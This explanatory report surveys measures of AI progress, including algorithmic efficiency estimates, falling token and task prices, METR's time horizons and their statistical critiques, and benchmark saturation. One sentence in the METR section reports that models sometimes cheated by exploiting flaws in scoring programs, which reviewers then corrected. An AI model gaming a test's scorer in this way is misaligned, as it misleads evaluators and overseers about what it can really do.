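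A later analysis of image recognition, by Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), found faster progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports their finding that the required compute halved every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. That interval includes the earlier estimate of 15 months, so the two results don't conflict.

### Estimates for language models

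Language models are harder to compare, because two models from different years rarely have exactly the same score. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, therefore fitted a formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, its amount of training text and its date. A later date has the same effect in the formula as extra parameters and extra text. Training compute is proportional to parameters times text, so the two growth rates add:

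1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

Here T_C, T_N and T_D are the times it takes better methods to double effective compute, effective parameters and effective data. For example, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

The compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months by one estimate, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold gain a year, which people usually round to three. Chips also deliver about 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, so the cost of training a model to a fixed level should fall about fourfold a year. If both rates held, a result that costs $1 million today would cost about $4,000 in four years.

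Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. They joined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k · ln F + b

The slope k shows how much a model gains from more compute, and b shows how good its methods are. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family contains four models that Meta trained with the same methods on different amounts of compute, so the differences within a family should come from compute alone. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b then rose by 0.297 a year, which reduces the compute needed for a fixed score by a yearly factor of

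e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This corresponds to a doubling time of 4.6 months, but the estimate is very uncertain. Small errors in k have large effects because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The first Llama family gives a fivefold gain a year, Llama 2 a fourfold gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain. With the statistical error of each estimate included, the yearly gain ranges from a factor of 1, which means no progress, to a factor of 50, which means a doubling every two months.

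### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because analysts follow different models. The sixfold figure describes models that set records for capability. Ho and colleagues also followed the models with the highest b, which got the most out of their compute, and found a ninefold gain a year, with a range from 3 to 40. A model can have a very high b without setting a capability record if it matches an older model's results with a fraction of the compute. Such catch-up progress is likely to be faster than progress at the frontier because the developer already knows the result is possible, can copy published methods and can choose the cheapest model size.

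The developer can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, which researchers call distillation. Suppose a large model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A small model that learns from it takes 10²³ and performs as well as earlier models that took 10²⁴. The small model seems to show a tenfold gain in efficiency, but only because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the large one. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their data for this reason. They were suspicious of the high figure from Llama 3.1. Distilling the smaller Llama 3.1 models would produce such a figure, but as far as they knew, Meta had not done so.

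Better data also counts as algorithmic progress in most of this research. Removing duplicate web pages, for example, lets a model learn more from the same compute, but developers can make that improvement only once. If test questions have leaked into the training text, a model can reach a fixed score with less compute even though the methods used to train it are no better, and an estimate based on benchmark scores would count that as progress too.

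Reasoning models also complicate the measurement, because they do more of their computation after training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, concentrating on later training of a smaller model. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting still scores well above GPT-4.5 in the ranking by Ho and colleagues, so the definition treats the change as a large efficiency gain. But GPT-5 also writes out long reasoning before it answers, and training compute does not include that computation.

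### Gains that depend on scale

The estimates for language models assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues considered this assumption the most important weakness of their approach, but lacked the data to test it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, tested it by retraining older kinds of network with and without individual innovations. They measured how much compute each innovation saved and extrapolated the results to larger models.

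Their baseline was the LSTM, a design that reads text one token at a time and was largely abandoned after the Transformer appeared in 2017. For a small Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations they tested together reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of only 7.9. At the compute levels of leading models in 2023, the estimated reduction since 2012 was 6,930-fold. Over 11 years, the larger gain equals a doubling every 10 months and the smaller one every 44 months. The same innovations therefore imply very different rates of progress, depending on the size of the model.

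The gains were also uneven over time. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the gain at large scale, measured logarithmically, and the Chinchilla result on balancing model size with training text accounts for most of the rest. Tadepalli calculates that innovations whose benefit grows with scale account for a factor of 2,700 in the total gain, and those that help equally at every size account for the remaining factor of about 2.6, or 9% a year.

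*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a deliberately extreme formula for this kind of progress. Let A be the quality of the available methods, T the training compute and C the resulting capability:

C = min(A, T) · T

If the quality of methods (A) rises from 10 to 100, the capability of a developer with training compute (T) of 100 rises from 1,000 to 10,000. The capability of a developer with T = 10 stays at 100, because it lacks the compute to use the better methods. Under this formula, a sudden, large improvement in methods would have a limited effect until training compute increased too.

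Another possible explanation is that researchers produced methods that work best at large scale because their employers kept building larger models. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that help at a fixed size, but past data can't show how many they would find. Under either explanation, a rate of efficiency improvement measured while compute was growing fast may not hold once that growth slows.

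| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Doubling time of efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 15 months | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy in image recognition | 9 months | 4 to 25 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss, 2012–2023 | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Joint score on 38 benchmarks | 4.6 months | 2.1 months to no progress |
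| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Loss, at the scale of leading models in 2023 | 10 months | – |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Loss, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | about 8 years | – |

The doubling times in the table are not interchangeable because each measures something different. The estimate of 8.4 months comes closest to a standard figure for language models, but it is an average over a period that includes one very large design change, the Transformer. Reasoning models may be another. Epoch AI judges that they improved performance as much as the Transformer did, at least on some benchmarks.

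### The densing law

Developers who want to run models on phones and laptops care more about the number of parameters than about training compute. Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, claim that the capability packed into each parameter grows exponentially. They define a model's density as

ρ = N_ref / N

where N is its number of parameters and N_ref is the number that a reference model would need to perform equally well. A model with 7 billion parameters that matches a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

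Xiao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density over time. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports that they used 29 open base models (models that have had only the first stage of training) and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Other papers give a doubling time of 3.5 months. At 3.3 months, density grows 12-fold a year, so matching the performance of a 70-billion-parameter model would take 5.6 billion parameters after one year, 450 million after two and 36 million after three.

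Density, as Xiao and colleagues define it, grows faster than algorithmic efficiency because it counts a model's size but not the compute used to train it. A developer can raise density by training a small model on far more text, as Meta did with Llama 3, or by distilling a larger one. Both methods can use a lot of compute. The result also depends on the choice of reference models and benchmarks, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure only relative density because nobody can measure a model's absolute capability. They still expect the law to hold for a considerable time.

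*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested the law on a different ability, the recall of facts. The study covers 100 models with downloadable parameters, released between September 2023 and June 2026, and fits their accuracy to

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · log₁₀ N + β₂ · months

A model with ten times as many parameters answered about 15 percentage points more questions correctly (β₁ = 0.149). If density doubled every 3.5 months, waiting that long should help as much as doubling the number of parameters. Accuracy at a fixed size should therefore rise by

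0.149 × log₁₀ 2 / 3.5 ≈ 0.013 a month

or about 15 percentage points a year. The measured rise was a tenth of that and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The uneven progress between reasoning and factual knowledge is strong evidence against a general law. Small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests, but models seem to store about as many facts per parameter as they did in 2023. This is consistent with the weaker factual knowledge of DeepSeek's smaller V4 model.

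### The price of a token

A model with fewer parameters does less arithmetic per token, so its owner can charge less. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at an equal level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The rate varies widely with the level of performance chosen, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) cites Epoch AI's results as falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The upper figure can describe only a short burst, because two years at that rate would cut a price of $10 to about a thousandth of a cent.

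Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked the price of running models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The price of reaching a given score fell between fivefold and tenfold a year, halving every 3.6 to 5.2 months. To estimate how much of this came from better algorithms, they looked only at open models, whose prices should stay close to cost because many companies can offer them. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining decline was about threefold a year.

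Tadepalli puts the figure behind this estimate at 3.2-fold (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) for a test of graduate-level science questions. He pools it with three estimates of training efficiency to get 2.5-fold a year, a doubling time of about nine months. The plausible range for the doubling time is four to 20 months.

Some improvements lower the price without reducing the number of operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* classes these as optimizations, which include storing numbers with fewer digits and organising the work so that chips spend less time waiting. It argues that such gains take a lot of work and always have a limit. For example, a developer who uses a third of a chip's top speed can at most triple that speed by using the chip better.

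Most studies of AI prices follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. Zhu's index instead covers the whole market for text and code, using 21,024 list prices from 86 providers. Official price indexes usually compare the price of the same product from month to month. If a company sells a model for $10 and then releases one that is twice as capable for $10, such an index records no change. Zhu therefore fitted the equation

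log p = α + βθ + δ_t

where p is a model's price, θ its capability and δ_t the effect of the month. The fall in δ_t from one month to the next is the fall in price at constant capability.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the prices of existing models fell by 7% a year. The price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), halving about every 16 months. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so all of the 40% decline came from buyers getting more capable models for similar money.

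The fall was very uneven. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. The rate also depends on which benchmarks define capability. Six benchmarks showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Leaving them out barely changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the yearly decline from 53% to 30% under one statistical treatment.

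Zhu's 40% decline is much slower than a fivefold fall, which is a decline of 80%. Following only the cheapest models closes part of the gap. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price fell 37% a year, and among those above the top quartile it fell 57%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the periods and performance levels studied. Zhu's index is also unweighted, so a model that hardly anyone uses counts as much as a popular one. In a subset of 56 models from 2025, prices fell faster when Zhu weighted them by use.

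### The price of a completed task

Buyers want finished work, and its cost depends on more than the price of a token. If p is the price per token, n the number of tokens in an attempt and q the chance of success, the expected cost of a completed task is

cost = p · n / q

assuming that the buyer can recognise failures and try again. Suppose an older model charges $10 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens and succeeds half the time. Each completed task costs $0.40. A newer model charges $2 per million, but it reasons at length, uses 200,000 tokens and succeeds 80% of the time. Its cost is $0.50. Tokens have become five times cheaper and the completed task 25% dearer.

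The 17-fold rise in token use with Gemini 2.5 Flash would more than cancel a tenfold fall in the price of a token.

The lowest available cost of a fixed task tends to fall even when the newest models cost more to use, because buyers can keep using an older model for as long as it remains on sale. For a single model, METR (2026) defines expenditure at a fixed score as the least money needed to reach a target score with that model. Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimated how the cost of completing tasks has changed across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. According to Zhu, they found that the cost has fallen 13-fold each year since 2023, halving every 3.2 months. Epoch AI presented the same rate in September 2026 under the headline "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology".

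Zhu's own calculation of the price per task neither confirms nor contradicts this. All 12 intervals include zero, so the price at constant capability may have fallen or risen. The data are weak for this purpose because Artificial Analysis counted the tokens only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply the same counts to every earlier month. The calculation also covers only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be the cheapest at some level of performance.

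Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the leading models on benchmarks rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because the models got larger and reasoned for longer. Over the same period, the price of reaching a given score fell fivefold to tenfold a year. Both trends can continue at once because developers spend the savings on harder problems.

Researchers disagree about whether rising bills will limit the use of AI. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, argues that they won't, because costs have risen only as fast as the tasks have grown. On the longest tasks that leading models can complete half the time, the models cost about 3% as much as a skilled person, and that share has not increased. If 3% is the cost of a single attempt, repeating failed attempts raises it to about 6%, and someone must also check the results, but AI is still much cheaper than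 human labour. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that harder tasks often require more steps, and that better training alone does not remove them. On this view, the cost of any particular task can keep falling while the cost of the hardest task a model can do stays high.

None of these rates can predict when a model will do something new. METR's measure gives a finite price only if a model can reach the target score. When no model can, there is no price from which to calculate a decline, and the first success makes the task possible but expensive. Hernandez and Brown raised the same problem in 2020. Before AlexNet, matching its accuracy with older methods might have taken an astronomical amount of compute, so a count that starts with AlexNet leaves out the progress that made its accuracy possible. They thought that new capabilities probably accounted for more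 of the progress in AI than the efficiency gains they could measure.

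## The length of tasks AI can complete

Prices and efficiency gains describe work that AI can already do, while METR's time horizon tracks how much harder that work has become. The time horizon is usually the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed it because benchmark scores were hard to relate to the real world. Most people can picture an hour of programming more easily than what a model can newly do when its test score rises from 60% to 70%.

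A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest about 30 hours. An easy task might be looking up a fact, and a harder one might be training a program to sort data into categories. Each task comes with written instructions and, usually, a program that checks the result.

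METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. About four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70. METR relies on an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that have no usable measurement, often because too few people succeeded.

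METR then gives the model the same instructions, along with software that lets it use tools, and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and correct those scores.

The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures. If t is a task's human time, the model's chance of success is

p(t) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

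The fit gives values for h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Take GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR estimated its horizon at 214 minutes. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to

p(t) = h/(h + t)

If the slope is 1, GPT-5 would succeed on 93% of 15-minute tasks, 78% of one-hour tasks and 31% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 54 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The slope of 1 is an assumption, but a realistic one. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours, a quarter of the 16-hour lower limit for its 50% horizon.

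When a model has a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length, it may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that, across 26 models, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A user who repeats a failed task will therefore often see it fail again. The cost formula in the previous section assumes that retries are independent, so it underestimates the cost of such tasks.

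### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The table lists METR's 50% horizons for models that were at or near the frontier. The first five estimates are from January 2026, before METR corrected a mistake in its calculations that March.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | before |
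| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | – | after |

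*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for Opus 4.6, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the one for Mythos Preview. The horizon grew at least 270-fold from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview in about three years, doubling roughly every four and a half months.

The mistake concerned regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme when data are scarce. It can flatten the success curve, and if a model solves most of the suite, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. Metavert reports that Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

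The correction has little effect on the growth rate. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, and the length of tasks AI can complete doubled six and a half times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

### Doubling times for three trend windows

METR has published growth rates for three trend windows and two versions of its task suite. All of them predate the correction.

| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Yearly growth, 228 tasks |
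|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The popular figure of seven months comes from METR rounding up 196 days, which is about six and a half months. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the larger suite, so the first row uses their old results in both columns.

Growth seems to have sped up. The 95% intervals for the doubling time, 162 to 223 days since 2019 and 107 to 161 days since 2023, don't overlap. But some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task suite, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower estimates for earlier models and higher ones for later models make the trend line steeper, and the doubling time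 since 2023 fell by 34 days even though most of the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

The 89-day rate is the least certain of the three, because it covers the fewest models and depends most on the latest horizons, which have the widest intervals. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with a horizon more than twice as long, which would be a doubling in about two months. But the two models' intervals overlap between 5.3 and 12.2 hours, so the data are also consistent with no change.

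### Why the scale stops at 16 hours

When METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, though that is twice as many as in the first suite. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models fail too few tasks for METR to locate the task length at which they would fail half.

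The task suite provides little evidence about the longest horizons. For a slope of 1, the formula can be rearranged as h = t · p/(1 − p), where h is the model's horizon, t is the typical length of the tasks and p is its success rate on them. If a model solves half of the 31 longest tasks, its horizon equals their typical length. If it solves three more, its success rate rises to about 60% and its horizon to 1.5 times that length, yet any of those three tasks might have an unclear instruction or a faulty scoring program. The upper limit for Opus 4.6, 66 hours, is more than twice as long as any task in the suite.

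METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), includes new tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

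These results fit how companies train their models, since reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Most of METR's original tasks can be checked this way, so its time horizon may have measured the AI abilities that improve fastest.

### Exponential or S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani, whose S-shaped fit came up earlier, challenged the exponential trend in February 2026. They used the 15 models that METR had labelled as state of the art, up to November 2025, and fitted the curve

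h(d) = γ · σ(k(d − d₀))

where d is a model's release date, γ the ceiling that the horizon approaches and d₀ the midpoint, at which growth in minutes is fastest. The best fit put the midpoint at 6 June 2025.

An S-curve of this form reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so the ceiling is twice the horizon at that point. On the suite that Ge and colleagues used, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The horizon at the midpoint was therefore about 100 minutes, and the ceiling is about 200 minutes, or three hours and 20 minutes.

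Models passed that ceiling almost immediately. Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the same suite in November 2025, though the lower end of its interval, 110 minutes, was still below the ceiling. Opus 4.6 was clearly above it in February 2026, since even the lower end of its interval is 5.3 hours. If the newer suite exaggerated Opus 4.6's horizon by 55%, as much as it raised GPT-5's, the lower end would still be 3.4 hours.

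The S-curve looked convincing because its root-mean-square error was only about five minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimize errors in minutes, while METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a ten-minute error on a three-hour horizon counts far more than a two-minute error on a four-minute horizon, so the S-curve follows the latest models and almost ignores the early ones. On a logarithmic scale, the two-minute error is much larger. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

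METR's reply to such fits is that it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and that the early part of an S-curve contains too little information about the ceiling. The formula shows why. Long before the midpoint it is nearly equal to

h(d) ≈ γ · e^(k(d − d₀))

Doubling γ and moving d₀ later by one doubling time leaves this expression unchanged. Two S-curves can therefore fit the early data equally well even if one has twice the ceiling of the other.

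Ge and colleagues had a second, more careful model, which later horizons have not refuted as clearly. It multiplies two S-curves to get capability, one for the base model and one for reasoning, because reasoning is useless without a strong base model and greatly increases what a strong one can do. When one curve levels off, the other can keep capability growing fast. Ge and colleagues see no guarantee of another breakthrough, unlike Kurzweil, who expected a new technology to arrive each time an old one leveled off.

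In the fitted model, the S-curve for base models reaches its midpoint on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. The statistical case for the model is weak. Its mean squared error was 204 with two S-curves, against 340 for METR's plain exponential. With two exponentials instead, the error was 2,875, although that version can reproduce a plain exponential and so could have done at least as well as METR's. The fitting method must have heavily affected these scores, so they are little evidence of which shape is right.

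Only models released after July 2026 can test the predicted plateau, and METR's older suite cannot measure models that strong. The continued exponential growth in the November update is evidence against a general plateau. Growth may still have slowed for work that a program can't check.

### Minutes as a measure of difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function f that the data could bend:

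log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. If f is a straight line, the formula is the same as METR's.

The fitted f was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

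If, for example, f rises a quarter as fast in this range as elsewhere, going from 2 to 30 minutes (almost four doublings) would take only about as much extra ability as one doubling outside the range.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their curve by fitting it to about four fifths of the task families (groups of similar tasks) and predicting results on the rest. Their curve predicted better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from six GPT-4-era models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same results, so the flat stretch does not change the latest horizons much.

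They also plotted ability, α, directly against release date. After they rescaled it to fit METR's chart, it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). So METR's straight line seems to describe steady growth in ability, though its minutes seem somewhat wrong in the middle of the scale. The match also makes it unlikely that the flat stretch caused the apparent acceleration since 2023, because ability does not depend on how f converts minutes.

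Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential pattern. Their statistical model doesn't use release dates, so the trend over time comes from the data alone. But it measures ability on an interval scale, so repeated doublings in task length become roughly equal steps in ability, and no AI model can be called "twice as able" as another.

This result also makes longer horizons harder to interpret, because f may not stay straight beyond 30 hours. If f flattens again between two days and two weeks, a small improvement in models could raise the horizon from two days to two weeks. If f gets steeper, the horizon could almost stop growing while models keep improving.

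### Errors in the human times

METR measured how long people took on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. An error that multiplies every time by the same factor would shift the trend line up or down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope, but a proportional error that grows with task length would change the slope. If the true time is proportional to the estimated time raised to a power κ, the true doubling time is the published one divided by κ. If κ were 0.9, METR would be overestimating the length of a 40-hour task relative to a short one, and the doubling time would be 146 days instead of 131.

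*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also ignores people's failed attempts, although someone who gives up after five hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. Including those attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

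ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, which could change the doubling time. In a note published by METR, Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, relays a colleague's similar concern. If the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR has misjudged how much growth sped up in 2025.

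The people METR hires are also new to each project. METR compares them to new employees or freelance contractors, who need longer than someone who already knows the code. The engineer who would do a two-hour task from the suite in practice may finish it much faster, up to ten times faster by Naam's estimate. At that speed, a model that can do two hours of a newcomer's work might save the engineer only 12 minutes.

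### Reliability and real work

Many jobs need more than a 50% chance of success. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at about the same rate, but they are not an independent check on the 50% horizons. Both come from the same fitted curve, which has only two parameters, so a change at one end of the curve also affects the other. Kwa points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on very hard tasks, because the extra successes flatten the curve.

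He thinks some work is not worth automating below 98% reliability. With a slope of 1, the 98% horizon is one forty-ninth of the 50% horizon, or about 20 minutes for a model with a 16-hour horizon. METR cannot check such a figure. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, and far fewer than 1% of those tasks could contain errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%.

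Companies have begun to publish success rates for their own research tasks, which are less tidy than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October 2026 its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. These four numbers are enough to draw a rough version of METR's curve if each range is represented by the geometric mean of its endpoints.

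| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 1.0 | 0.66 | – |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, nearly as fast as in METR's series since 2023, while the 80% horizon barely grew. The 80% result is sensitive to small changes in the data because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to about 15 minutes. If the October success rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. The tasks may also have changed, since researchers tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve.

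The calculation may help explain a disagreement about the pace of progress. Naam estimates the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, and argues that it grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. Someone who looked at the 50% horizon could reach a much more optimistic conclusion from the same company's data.

Length explains only part of what makes real work difficult. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, 35% of attempts to launch them and 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that serve models to users. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. An agent's code may pass every automatic test and still need hours of work before a team can use it.

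### Horizons in other fields

METR has applied the method outside software and found similar exponential growth, though the horizons differ widely in length. According to Kwa, horizons in mathematics are close to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. He estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with roughly two hours for software tasks.

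In some fields the method hardly works, because how long a task takes people doesn't predict whether AI will succeed at it. METR saw this with questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, who found only a weak link between human time and AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. OpenAI found no relationship between the price of freelance programming jobs and a model's success on them, although the price should reflect how many hours a job takes. If AI is equally likely to succeed on a ten-minute task and a ten-hour one, the fitted curve is almost flat, and the task length at which it crosses 50% means very little.

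The method works better for cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, separately tracks the length of cyber tasks AI can complete. Its estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the faster trend. Doubling every eight months is 2.8-fold growth a year, while doubling every 4.7 months is 5.9-fold, so a forecast based on the first estimate would have been too low by half after one year.

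### Twice the horizon and twice the capability

News reports often treat the horizon as a measure of overall quality. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), for example, says METR found that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The table shows what a doubling changes by applying METR's formula, again with a slope of 1, to models with eight-hour and 16-hour horizons.

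| Length of task | Success with an 8-hour horizon | Success with a 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 89% | 94% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 67% |
| 40 hours | 17% | 29% |
| 400 hours | 2.0% | 3.8% |

The second model fails about half as often on short tasks, but this hardly changes its success rate because failures there are already rare. On very long tasks, it succeeds almost twice as often but still fails nearly every time. The largest gain in percentage points is on tasks of about 11 hours, where success rises only from 41% to 59%.

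The amount of human work that a model saves also depends on how long it takes to check its results and repair its failures. Suppose an engineer gives a model 100 one-hour tasks and spends 15 minutes checking each result. If the model fails 11 times and each failure takes an hour to repair, the engineer works about 36 hours. A second model with twice the horizon fails six times. Kwa expects the remaining failures of a better model to be more complicated, so suppose each one takes an hour and a half to repair. The engineer then works about 34 hours, or about 6% less.

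## Capability measured by benchmark scores and indexes

Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly instead of a length of time. Such scores can rise very fast, but they cannot exceed 100%. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% at the tier's launch in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. That is a little over four doublings in 14 months, and a fifth is impossible. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

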